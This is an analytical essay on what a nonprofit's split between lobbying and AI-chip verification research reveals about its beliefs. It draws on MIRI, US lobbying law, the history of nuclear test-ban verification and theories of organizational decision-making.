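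For groups that want an international halt, the law's treatment of treaties matters most. Under the eCFR rule, a treaty that the president must submit to the Senate counts as legislation once the president's representative begins negotiating its position with the other prospective parties. Until then, a charity that has chosen the 501(h) schedule can promote a draft treaty, even to senators, without the treaty itself counting as legislation. It can also urge the White House to open talks. Asking Congress to pass a resolution in favor of talks would be lobbying, because a resolution is a legislative act.

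Once negotiations began, a meeting with a senator to support the same treaty would count as direct lobbying, and so could a meeting with an American negotiator if its main purpose was to influence the treaty. A charity's reported lobbying could jump from nothing to $500,000 even though its staff were doing the same work as the year before. The limit would start to matter just when persuading senators had become most useful. If the president made an agreement that did not need the Senate's consent, this rule would not apply, and the charity might report no lobbying.

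### Tax status as an explanation

MIRI has given its tax status as a reason for doing less policy work. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI called itself "somewhat limited" by its 501(c)(3) status and mentioned its partners with more freedom to do advocacy. When Roko asked what MIRI was doing, a member of its communications team replied that it did some work in Washington, but that its status limited this. Neither statement specifies which lobbying test MIRI uses, and the $550,000 ceiling applies only if MIRI has chosen the 501(h) schedule.

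The law is probably only part of the explanation. In an earlier forum exchange about whether MIRI should have a policy division, a staff member cited the legal limit and said that MIRI preferred to give technical advice to allies, including CAIP. But a colleague said that MIRI focused on the public because dealing with policymakers was far outside its expertise. If the law were the only obstacle, MIRI could have set up a sister organization to lobby, as one reader suggested.

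Such an organization would usually be a 501(c)(4), as CAIP was. It can lobby without a dollar limit to promote its social mission, but donors can't deduct their gifts. For a donor who has a 35 percent marginal tax rate and can deduct gifts to charity, a $1,000 gift to a 501(c)(3) costs $650 after tax, while $650 given to a 501(c)(4) funds only $650 of work. The lobbying has to do 54 percent more good per dollar before the donor should prefer it. Many foundations and corporate matching programs can't give to a 501(c)(4). The former CAIP employee estimated that such restrictions put about 38 percent of US giving out of reach.

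Several groups accept these costs and run two organizations. The Center for AI Safety, for example, has a separate Action Fund for advocacy. Anyone who examined only the charity's accounts would miss the Action Fund's lobbying. MIRI relied on independent allies, which left it exposed to their donors' decisions. When CAIP closed, MIRI lost one of the allies that could lobby more freely. MIRI then had more reason to lobby itself, but its legal limits hadn't changed.

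Low lobbying spending is therefore weak evidence that a charity has little faith in lobbying. Its leaders may think lobbying is the best use of money and still spend only 7 percent of an $8 million budget on it, or much less if they fear the vague default test, have a partner that lobbies, or do advocacy that the law doesn't count. Spending close to the legal limit is stronger evidence of what they believe. A charity that reports $540,000 of lobbying against a limit of $550,000 probably values lobbying highly and might have spent several times as much if the law had allowed it.

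## Why groups that think political will is missing still do verification research

Legal limits on lobbying may push a charity toward research, but they don't explain why it would study verification. In their draft international agreement of November 2025, Scher and colleagues on MIRI's governance team call the proposal "technically sufficient" to hold off superintelligence if governments implemented it today, but say the political will to do so does not yet exist. Under the simple rule, people who believe this should be campaigning, but they wrote a detailed plan for finding and inspecting AI chips, and seven months later one of them published a catalog of 28 ways to check what AI researchers are doing.

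### How much of verification is solved

The plan can be sufficient only if AI developers continue to need thousands of expensive chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in three years a cluster of 16 H100 processors, the largest that the agreement would leave unmonitored, could do what takes 432 of them today. The draft agreement would therefore ban research into better algorithms, but governments would then have to verify that ban too. The drafters also concede that it is hard to predict how well their measures would work against secret projects.

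Three months before the draft came out, Scher gave a talk called *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), in which he named political will as the most obvious missing piece. He then named others, such as finding small data centers and making sure nobody was secretly doing banned research. He described the methods for monitoring chip use as early-stage research, and his proposals for checking the research ban as something of a "kitchen sink approach".

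Scher's later paper on the research ban, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), cites a finding by his colleague Peter Barnett that researchers developed around half of the innovations used in two AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half of what the draft agreement allows outside monitored facilities, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

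Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a secret team would eventually want a large cluster. Inspectors at large clusters could review the code for each training run and stop any run that used an unfamiliar method. But a team with its own large secret data center would escape this check, and Scher considers such data centers the hardest problem. They would become more dangerous if AI systems took over most AI research, because a secret project would then need chips but no human experts who might talk. Governments could start rewarding whistleblowers and interviewing researchers without much preparation, but most monitoring of chip use needs significant development first. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban.

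These papers show that MIRI's researchers consider verification a real problem, but not that they consider it a bigger problem than the lack of political will.

### Research before a political opening

A group deciding what to fund this year has to consider which obstacle will matter when the work is finished. Suppose verification tools take five years to develop, as Harack and colleagues estimate for rules about computation. Suppose also that an AI disaster in 2030 creates the political will for a halt, and that this will lasts two years. Researchers who start in 2026 will finish in 2031, a year before the will fades. If they wait until 2030 to start, they will finish in 2035, three years too late. A group could therefore be sure that will is the only thing missing in 2026 and still put its whole budget into verification, if it expected the will to arise without its help.

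Scher and colleagues give a similar reason for their work. They want measures ready for negotiation and rapid adoption when world leaders decide to act. They also propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which governments might accept before a halt. In its 2025 appeal, MIRI said it wanted its governance team to work out what governments could do at different levels of political will and turn the answers into "shovel-ready packages" for politicians.

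Preparing to verify a treaty can take decades. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing concepts that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on the lessons of arms control for AI, Daley (2026) cites this work as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement, though he thinks AI can't wait two decades.

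The argument is weaker if governments could do the same work quickly once they cared. They have far more money and engineers than a nonprofit, and Harack and colleagues think that some devices might take only months. In that case, early research would mainly save governments from starting with the wrong design. A 1989 article in Physics Today described a similar pattern in nuclear arms control. Government agencies were reluctant to explore new ideas because they feared losing room for political maneuver. Officials interested in progress sometimes welcomed independent scientists as "scouts", who explored technical problems that government experts could work through quickly once they had permission. On this account, outside research is most useful while governments are unwilling to do their own.

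### Getting a hearing and showing seriousness

Verification research can also help create political will. MIRI reports that people in government and at think tanks have found its governance team's write-ups insightful, and that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers invited Scher to speak about AI verification on an expert panel. An official who would hesitate to meet a campaigner may agree to meet a specialist, who can then explain why a halt is necessary. The spending would look like research even though it was partly meant to persuade. However, MIRI's account doesn't show that these officials would have ignored MIRI without the technical papers.

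Even if nobody uses the results, the research may have signalling value, which comes from what it leads others to believe about the organization or its cause. Suppose a reputation for seriousness is worth $1 million to any group that wants a halt. A group with good engineers can produce research that withstands expert criticism for $400,000. A group without them would have to spend $1.5 million, so it doesn't try. Officials who know this can take good research as evidence of competence.

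The signal works only if it is hard to fake. A long report may no longer be enough, since a language model can write one in minutes, but a monitoring device that outside experts had tried and failed to cheat would be convincing. Admitting a proposal's drawbacks can also be a credible signal. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement would give up the US lead in AI, forgo beneficial capabilities and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. A group that only wanted attention would have little reason to publish those admissions.

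A group that does verification research for its signalling value bases its spending on what it thinks officials respect. It might spend just as much if it thought verification was already good enough.

### Three inspections or seven

Another reason to do verification research is to take an argument away from opponents of an agreement. The history of the nuclear test ban is the best evidence on whether that works. Starting in 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a permanent end to nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet government regarded more than a few visits as spying.

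The two sides moved closer on the number of inspections. In August 1960, according to a chronology in Time, the Soviet Union proposed three a year when the United States was suggesting 20. Kennedy later told Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, that the Americans had come down from 12 to 20 inspections to eight to ten. By February 1963 they were asking for seven, and Khrushchev was offering two or three. He believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had already agreed to between two and four, which Dean denied. The two conversations they disagreed about had taken place without an interpreter, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

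In September 1962, Soviet and American scientists tried to help by endorsing automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of meetings on arms control. Kennedy refused to rely on them. His science adviser told him that too little was known about Soviet earthquakes, and Kennedy told Khrushchev that monitoring would take many more than the two or three stations the Soviets had offered. In March 1963, The Harvard Crimson reported that advances in seismology had made the American demand for inspections seem unwarranted.

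Seismology could not determine the number, however. Daley describes three and seven as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. According to a 1998 article in Physics Today, scientists at technical talks in 1959 also disagreed along national lines about how to interpret data, with the Americans consistently stressing the limitations of monitoring.

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow inspections. Within three weeks, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater but allowed them underground. As the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections inside the Soviet Union.

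The governments quickly banned the tests they could monitor from outside, which could suggest that verification was the obstacle to a complete ban. But governments that badly wanted a complete ban would probably not have given it up over four inspections a year, and in August 1963 the United States began preparing a new series of higher-yield underground tests. Even historians with access to the secret memos still face the problem of telling whether verification or a lack of political will prevented a complete ban.

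### The seismic stations near Semipalatinsk

The argument continued into the 1980s. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States also stopped. The Reagan administration declined. On May 28, 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and three around the American site in Nevada. American researchers had the first Soviet station in place by July 9, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, a paper about the project.

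The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives the project's purpose as "to demonstrate that verification is not an obstacle" to a moratorium or ban. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), a leading Soviet scientist told reporters that the Soviet side had approved the project to convince skeptics. NRDC expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year on what it called its largest single initiative. It funded the work because it thought verification was not the obstacle and wanted to prove it, so the simple rule would wrongly infer from this spending that NRDC thought verification was the obstacle.

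The stations also gave researchers new data. According to a grant summary on Grantome, earlier regional data had come from Iran, Afghanistan and India, and the seismic waves had crossed geologically active regions on the way. The researchers began with surface seismometers and planned to put more sensitive ones in boreholes 300 feet deep. NRDC expected these to detect explosions at the test site equivalent to a few tons of TNT, when the treaty limit was 150,000 tons. The Soviet Union wasn't testing in 1986, so the stations had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record at first. In September 1987, American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions to demonstrate the stations' sensitivity and study how well high-frequency waves traveled.

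NRDC also used the project to campaign. Its staff briefed members of Congress, did media tours in Chicago and New York, and spoke at universities and citizens' meetings, so the $2.4 million would have been hard to divide between research and advocacy.

On August 8, 1986, the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. NRDC gave its project credit for the vote, because some moderate representatives had seen the project as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. The stations were therefore also useful to the Soviet government as a signal. A state that planned to cheat would have been less willing to let foreign scientists install instruments beside its test site, although allowing them was less risky while it wasn't testing.

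NRDC was not a neutral judge of its own influence. Christopher Paine, who worked on the legislation for Representative Ed Markey, remembers a different contribution in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History*. He had designed the cutoff to be reciprocal so that opponents couldn't call it unilateral disarmament. The vote surprised even supporters of a test ban, but it had no direct effect because the House dropped the measure in negotiations with the Senate that autumn.

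Accounts of the longer-term effects are mostly favorable, but many come from participants or their allies. In a Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko conclude that nongovernmental organizations can achieve what politicians cannot. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* credits four physicists, including NRDC's Thomas Cochran and the Academy's Evgeny Velikhov, with breaking the deadlock over a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. They proposed that each country let the other measure one of its tests. The governments did this in 1988, and the Senate consented to the treaty in 1990. This was a success for the physicists, but the treaty still allowed testing, which NRDC had wanted to help end.

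The Soviet side may also have been willing before the stations existed. von Hippel (2013), another of the four physicists, writes that Velikhov was one of Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers, and that Gorbachev and his liberal advisers wanted to end the nuclear arms race. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) describe their good fortune in taking part in a political opening. The case is therefore stronger evidence that research can help people use such an opening than that research can create one.

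### Verification research as a way to delay

Governments can also promote verification research to delay an agreement they don't want. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) accuse the Reagan and Bush administrations of doing this with a complete test ban. Paine had joined NRDC by then, so he was criticizing old opponents, but the paper cites some of the administrations' own statements.

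The dispute was over how accurately seismologists could measure the yield, or explosive power, of Soviet tests. The official uncertainty was a factor of two, which meant that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring within the 150-kiloton legal limit, and an equal chance of measuring above 600 kilotons, so no government could count on the error to hide its cheating. Seismologists could also have reduced the uncertainty factor from 2 to about 1.5 by combining three independent kinds of measurement.

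The administration preferred a technique called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable at a rate that indicates the yield. The testing country has to announce the explosion and let the technicians in beforehand, so CORRTEX cannot detect secret tests. It could check compliance with a 150-kiloton limit but not with a complete ban.

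Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior post at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw the limitations of CORRTEX, a technique for measuring the yield of nuclear tests, as virtues. They reasoned that the more time everyone spent on irrelevant monitoring techniques, the easier it would be to resist a complete test ban. The White House had already turned down a congressional proposal for 12 government seismic stations in the Soviet Union, even as officials complained that seismologists had no hard data from there. When the two countries tried CORRTEX on an American test in 1988, it reportedly gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismologists measured the same explosion at 140 kilotons.

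NRDC and the Reagan administration both put money and effort into verification. NRDC wanted to bring a test ban closer, while the administration, if van der Vink and Paine are right, wanted to hold one off. Their techniques were better evidence of these aims than their spending was, because NRDC gathered data that could help verify a complete ban, while the administration promoted a method that couldn't.

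For AI, the difference may be harder to see. A government that wanted years of research on secure chips before accepting any limits could quote Scher's statement that some mechanisms need urgent development. Daley expects opponents of AI limits to treat every hypothetical way of cheating as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. Researchers who honestly list unsolved problems help those opponents make that argument, even if the research eventually solves some of them.

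### When leaders will not sign what they cannot check

A lack of verification may be one reason political will is missing, though the two-factor model treats the two as independent. In his 2025 talk, Scher said verifiability seems very important for treaties "to actually go through". Western governments took this position on the test ban because they thought an agreement without rigorous controls would set a bad precedent for later ones, according to ADST (2016), a collection of diplomats' recollections.

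This dependence can change which constraint is binding. In belief 1 of the model, verification starts at 40 percent and will at 20 percent, which gives an 8 percent chance of a halt, and will is the binding constraint. If better verification also reassures leaders, so that ten more points of verification add five points of will, the chance of a halt rises to 50 percent times 25 percent, or 12.5 percent. Ten more points of will alone would raise it only to 12 percent. Verification is then the binding constraint, although will is still scarcer.

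A group can therefore say that political will is missing while holding either view of the binding constraint. Scher and colleagues write that leaders who understood the extreme risks would act, so they seem to expect will to come mainly from that understanding. But they also say that the parties don't trust each other and must be able to verify compliance to their own satisfaction. A leader might understand the danger and still refuse to stop while a rival could continue in secret.

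Daley points out that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. A country that expected a lasting advantage from reaching superintelligence first would not want a halt, however well inspectors could enforce it.

Verification can even reduce political will. Khrushchev objected to inspections because he thought they would expose Soviet secrets, and Daley expects similar fears about data centers. In the example, if the extra ten points of verification came from intrusive inspections that reduced will by five points, the chance of a halt would fall from 8 to 7.5 percent. Research that made inspections less intrusive could increase will without making cheating any easier to detect. An observer would count it as verification research, though its whole benefit would come from increasing political will.

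Political will also affects how much verification a government considers enough. The Nixon and Ford administrations knowingly accepted the factor-of-two uncertainty. They reasoned that the United States would notice a sustained program of illegal tests, and that a single undetected test would bring little military advantage. The Reagan administration cited the same uncertainty as a reason to renegotiate the treaty, although seismologists could by then make more precise estimates. If a campaign had persuaded that administration to want a test ban, it might also have judged the existing seismometers adequate.

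## Whether an organization has one belief to infer

The two-factor model assumes that MIRI has one set of beliefs and that its budget is fixed, so more money for advocacy means less for verification. Both assumptions can be wrong. People who ask what MIRI believes also make the first one, even though MIRI has several leaders and two teams that do different work.

### A budget without a pie

During a forum discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a reader asked how MIRI had divided its budget among past projects. Duncan Sabien, who works there, replied that MIRI doesn't usually have "a pie that must be divided up carefully". As far as he can tell, people ask whether a project is worth doing and, if so, look for a way to pay for it. MIRI always needs to fund its core administration, and it has a pool of money it can use fairly freely. Allies may pay for a specific project if MIRI falls short.

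Sabien said that different people and groups within MIRI champion different projects, and that a project has little chance unless someone with a clear and ambitious vision owns it. The people also change, and he called MIRI nearly a ship of Theseus, after the old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship once every plank has been replaced.

He stressed that this was his opinion as an employee, not MIRI's position, and that he couldn't speak for Soares, Yudkowsky or Bourgon. Those three presumably have the most say over large spending decisions, so his account is better evidence of how projects start than of how they win approval.

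If he is right, the split partly reflects which projects people happened to propose. Suppose a group funds every idea its leaders consider good enough. This year the staff propose three advertising campaigns at $1 million each and one verification study at $200,000, and all four pass. Advocacy gets 94 percent of the money, even if the leaders think the study is the best of the four. The leaders would have spent more on verification if anyone had proposed a second good study.

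MIRI's own figures support him in part. MIRI said it might spend more than $10 million in 2026, instead of the projected $8 million, depending on growth and projects. After the large gifts arrived, it said it could be much more confident about hiring and ambitious plans. But its budget looks fairly steady from 2019 to 2024, when it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year and also gave up its main research strategy and adopted a new one.

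Some resources are fixed even when money isn't. In its appeal, MIRI said it wanted to free up more hours for the spokespeople who were already proving effective. Soares can't use the same hour to meet a senator and work on a draft treaty, however much donors give.

### The garbage-can model

Sabien's description resembles an old theory of how organizations make decisions. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes "organized anarchies", with universities as the main example. Their goals are inconsistent or vague, their members don't really understand how their work produces results, and people drift in and out of decisions.

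In an organized anarchy, problems, solutions and participants turn up more or less independently of one another, and so do occasions for a decision, such as a hire or a contract. Each occasion is a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. In textbook accounts, by contrast, an organization starts with a problem, compares the options and picks the best.

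Suppose a nonprofit unexpectedly receives $500,000 while its communications director is abroad. An engineer has a half-finished design for a device that monitors AI chips, so the nonprofit spends the money on the device. If the money had arrived a month later, the engineer might have been away, and the nonprofit might have spent it on a film instead. An observer who took the spending as a judgment about verification would be mistaken, because it depended on which staff were available when the money arrived.

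Cohen and colleagues turned the idea into a computer simulation with 10 decisions, 20 problems and 10 participants. In each of 20 periods, participants put energy into the open decision that seems closest to completion, and problems move between decisions by the same rule. The organization makes a decision once participants have put in enough energy to deal with every problem attached to it. Sometimes this resolves the problems. But participants may also make a decision quickly, before any problem is attached to it, which Cohen and colleagues call oversight, or after its problems have moved to another decision, which they call flight.

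The researchers simulated an organization under 324 combinations of workload, structure and timing. Only 40 percent of decisions resolved any problem. On average, the organization failed to make one of its ten decisions but left 12.3 of its 20 problems unsolved. Under a structure that let any problem attach to any decision, 26 percent of decisions resolved a problem, compared with 58 percent when each decision was open to only two particular problems.

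These numbers follow from the program's assumptions, which the researchers based on studies of universities. They are not measurements of real decisions. Cohen and colleagues claimed only that the theory describes part of what almost any organization does. The theory fits a university better than a group that wants a halt, because the group's goal is clear. But such a group, like a university, is unsure how its work produces results, because nobody knows a reliable way to make governments want a halt.

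Where the garbage-can model applies, an organization's split between research and advocacy should fluctuate with absences and the timing of gifts, and two groups with identical beliefs could have very different budgets. One year's accounts would then provide almost no evidence of belief. An average over many years would be better evidence, since some of the accidents would cancel out.

### Resource allocation from below

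Joseph Bower of Harvard Business School found a more orderly process in large companies. He argued in a 1970 book that managers close to the work define investment projects, middle managers choose which ones to back, and top managers influence the outcome mostly through the rules and incentives they set. Robert Burgelman of Stanford developed this into a theory in which projects inside a company compete for its resources. Projects outside the official strategy can still gain resources gradually if they do well by the company's internal criteria, and leaders may later change the strategy to fit them.

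On this account, the split should drift for years toward whichever kind of work the rules favor. Suppose a nonprofit has six communicators and four researchers, and its director gives each new post to the team with the longest backlog of requests. Officials keep asking for technical briefings, so four of the next five posts go to research. The nonprofit now has seven communicators and eight researchers. It has gone from mostly advocacy to mostly research, but nobody there has discussed whether verification or political will is the greater obstacle.

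### How Intel left the memory business

Burgelman's best-known evidence comes from the chip company Intel. In *Fading Memories* (1994), he compared how Intel's position developed in two memory businesses and in microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs. One memory business was DRAM, the chips that hold data while a computer is working. Intel had been the first company to succeed with DRAM, but it struggled to compete with Japanese manufacturers. Rumelt explains in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that the Japanese companies made fewer defective chips because they had more automated factories and spent more on controlling the production process.

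Intel's rule was to give scarce factory capacity to the products that earned the highest margin on each wafer, the silicon disk that a factory cuts into chips. In a hypothetical case where a wafer earned $1,000 as memory chips and $3,000 as microprocessors, a production planner following the rule would make microprocessors, without needing an opinion about Intel's future. As competition reduced the profits on memory, planners following the rule shifted capacity to microprocessors before Intel officially changed its corporate strategy.

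Intel's leaders were slower, and at the end of 1984 top management still had to decide whether to leave DRAM, according to Burgelman's (2005) teaching case *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision*. Andy Grove, who later became chief executive, recalled that even after ten years in the business "Intel still stood for memories", in a passage quoted by the business website Commoncog. Earnings fell to one cent a share in 1985, and the company lost $173 million in 1986. By then microprocessors were profitable and growing, which Rumelt says made it easier to give up memory.

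Someone who saw Intel's factory schedules in 1984 might have concluded that its leaders no longer believed in memory chips. The leaders still did, but Intel was about to leave the memory business. Likewise, a nonprofit's spending may predict its next few years better than its strategy documents do, but a donor who uses that spending to infer its leaders' judgment about political will could be badly misled.

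MIRI's research staff in 2022 reflected what its leaders had believed years earlier, whereas Intel's use of its factories changed before its leaders' beliefs did. So when an organization's spending doesn't match its statements, an observer can't assume that the spending is out of date, or that it reveals what the leaders really think.

One company's history can't show how often this happens. A nonprofit that wants a halt also has no measure like Intel's profit margin for ranking its projects. A backlog of requests or a count of press mentions could have a similar effect, but these measures are vaguer, and a director could overrule them more easily.

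### What leaders choose not to stop

Leaders who don't choose projects can still veto them. Intel's top managers could have ordered the factories to make more memory chips. They didn't, but this is weak evidence of what they believed, because they had accepted a general rule and may not have noticed the combined effect of thousands of routine production decisions. Burgelman uses the term "strategic recognition" for the step in which top managers see the importance of something people below them have already started.

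Leaders of a small nonprofit almost certainly know about its large projects, and at MIRI they did much of the work themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which MIRI said cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. This spending is therefore good evidence that at least two of MIRI's leaders thought persuasion was worth a lot of money.

Leaders' acceptance of a project that other people champion is weaker evidence of their beliefs than a free choice would be. Suppose a director thinks that a verification project costing $300,000 a year does only as much good as $200,000 of advocacy. Stopping it early would cost $150,000 in severance pay and goodwill. If the project has one year left, moving the money would gain the equivalent of only $100,000 of advocacy, so she lets it finish. If the staff want to commit to three more years, refusing would gain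 $300,000, so she should refuse. Renewing a project is therefore stronger evidence of her beliefs than letting one finish. If leaders renew an allocation for several years, that is some evidence that they don't think it much worse than the alternatives.

### Three directors who disagree

Even a few leaders may not share one belief. Lisa Thiergart's published dissent showed that senior people at MIRI disagreed about what MIRI was best at. If one director wants to spend everything on advocacy and the other wants to spend everything on research, they may settle on half each. Under the simple rule, we would then infer that they believe the two obstacles are equally serious, though neither of them does.

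Voting can produce stranger results. Suppose three directors agree that their group should spend most of its money on advocacy only if political will is the scarcer factor and the group is good at persuasion.

| | Is will scarcer? | Are we good at persuasion? | Spend mostly on advocacy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
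| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The directors reject advocacy by two to one if they vote directly on the budget, but choose it if they vote on each of the two reasons and let the results decide the budget. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Because the same three directors can reach either budget without changing their beliefs, an observer who didn't know the voting procedure couldn't infer from the budget what most of them thought about political will.

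### When the single-mind assumption is good enough

Researchers who study companies have found that leaders seldom get a whole organization to carry out a deliberate plan. In its description of Burgelman's later book on Intel, the publisher Simon & Schuster calls the prospects for the "rational actor model", which treats an organization as one mind, "relatively modest". It describes strategy in Intel's early period as closer to a competition among projects. But Intel had thousands of employees and several layers of managers, so it is a poor guide to a group whose leaders know everyone by name.

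Treating an organization as having a single set of beliefs is probably reasonable when two or three people know every project, control most of the money and compare research with advocacy at least once a year. They also need to roughly agree on the obstacles, or one of them needs the final say. Many groups of 10 to 30 people funded by general donations could meet these conditions. A group of 200 with separately funded departments usually couldn't, because the head of research can't spend the advocacy department's grants and may never see its plans.

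MIRI comes fairly close to having one belief to infer. It has a small leadership and a written strategy, and it has put policy and communications first since 2023. Its leaders evidently accept a budget in which outreach takes about 40 percent of spending. A change of five percentage points in that share would be little evidence of a change in belief, though, since one ally's offer to pay for a project could account for it.

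A university institute is at the other extreme. Each professor raises grants and picks doctoral students, and the institute's split between research and advocacy results from those separate choices. An observer could still infer something about a professor's beliefs from their projects, but the institute's overall split may not reflect anyone's beliefs.

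## How outside observers have misread allocations

Even when an organization's leaders largely agree, outsiders can infer the wrong belief from its work. According to the transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (Open Philanthropy, 2013), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, opened a 2013 meeting with MIRI by admitting that he and others often told each other its strategy was bad. He then said he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why, and he asked about it before arguing.

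### Logic research and the future of AI

In the 2010s MIRI published little about neural networks, which learn from data and were then transforming AI. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* set out a research agenda with sections on decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. Decision theory is the study of how to choose between actions. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has, such as whether a very large number is prime. Vingean reflection concerns how an agent can reason about a successor smarter than itself.

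MIRI's agent foundations agenda was easy to misread as a forecast that advanced AI would be symbolic, following explicit logical rules written by people. *My take on agent foundations*, a forum post, describes a related misconception as common, namely that the goal was to build a general AI with a decision theory module, a logic module and so on. Its author had not discussed the matter with MIRI, so the post is better evidence of what people assumed than of what MIRI intended.

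Soares had explained MIRI's intentions in *MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 article for its website. He wrote that MIRI did not distinguish between types of AI software or make strong claims about how soon they would become superintelligent. It chose problems by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler.

Soares's example is a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Researchers already knew, in principle, how to make such a computer maximize a score. It could consider every program, up to some length, that might be producing the score, discard those that didn't fit its observations, and take the actions that the rest predicted would score highest. It could do all this without looking inside the programs. To make diamond, though, it would have to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world, and still recognize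 them after learning that atoms are made of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write that program even for an unlimited computer, and Soares took this as a sign that some basic concept was missing.

In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation. This would take far too long in practice, and he did not expect anyone to run such an algorithm. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion 46 years later, did not search this way, but its designers needed the concepts of a game tree and a search through it. Shannon's paper was useful, but it would have been a mistake to read it as a forecast that chess computers would examine every possible game.

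MIRI's other explanations make the same point. According to *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, MIRI was not imagining a specific AI system that would fail catastrophically for lack of a theory of logical uncertainty. In *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky that MIRI also published, researchers at a fictional institute study how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. They study it as a simple case of a difficult theoretical problem they think rocket builders are overlooking, not because they plan to travel by cannonball.

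Soares said that MIRI looked for "uncrowded" problems, which ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve. That rule could lead an institute to avoid neural networks even if it was certain they would win out over other approaches, because so many others were already working on them.

In the same article, Soares wrote that making AI go well was also a global coordination problem and that solving it was important. In 2015 MIRI still specialized almost entirely in technical research and left coordination to others, because it had chosen its researchers for their ability in mathematics and computer science rather than their political skill. An observer applying the simple rule would wrongly conclude that MIRI thought political obstacles were minor.

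The critics were right that Yudkowsky had been skeptical of neural networks. In 2008 he complained that they had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years. In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not expected more layers of transformers, the networks behind modern chatbots, to get as far as GPT-4, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong. His defenders reply that his main objection was about safety, because nobody could see how neural networks reached their answers, and that his mistake was mostly about timing.

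Soares's article wasn't entirely neutral about design. He expected any highly reliable AI to need at least some components built from the ground up for safety and transparency. That is a claim about what safe AI would require, so it is compatible with a forecast that companies would build something else first. He also acknowledged that it was controversial to claim that the problems MIRI studied would matter whatever form AI took. One skeptic on the AI Alignment Forum answered that standard machine-learning ideas explained AlphaGo, a Go-playing program based on neural networks, better than MIRI's theories did, and expected the same to be true of the first powerful AI systems. This objection is more serious than the one about symbolic AI because it applies even if MIRI made no forecast.

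The argument about symbolic AI resurfaced on the Effective Altruism Forum during MIRI's 2025 fundraiser. A critic said that around 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky had still considered symbolic AI more likely than deep learning, the modern form of neural networks, to lead to general AI, and that he had later switched without explaining why. Another participant quoted a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that old-fashioned symbolic systems would not produce general intelligence "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon". The critic stood by the claim, citing a Facebook discussion from memory. In January 2026, after finding the old comments, the critic added a note that some important details had been wrong and that readers should treat the recollection as unreliable.

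Sabien, the MIRI employee who had described its loose budgeting, said the choice between deep learning and symbolic AI had never been crucial to MIRI's case. As he understood Yudkowsky, any system capable enough to do what people most want from AI would be extremely hard to make safe. The critic replied that nobody could be so confident of extinction without specific assumptions about how the technology works. That dispute is still open, and the topics of MIRI's old papers can't settle it because it is about whether MIRI's argument is sound.

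*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* shows a critic being more careful. Its author first planned to claim that a dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, and chose examples to match. The author then realized it would be hard to defend the claim that these beliefs were his main "animating predictions".

### A change of priorities reported as an exit

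When MIRI changed its strategy, a news aggregator reported in a headline that MIRI was dropping technical research to focus exclusively on policy. In its announcement, MIRI named policy, communications and research as its three objectives. The research included technical alignment and work to support the other two. Although research would probably rank below the other two, MIRI said it was continuing its alignment programs and expanding the research team, so the headline might have led mathematicians who believed it to miss a chance to apply.

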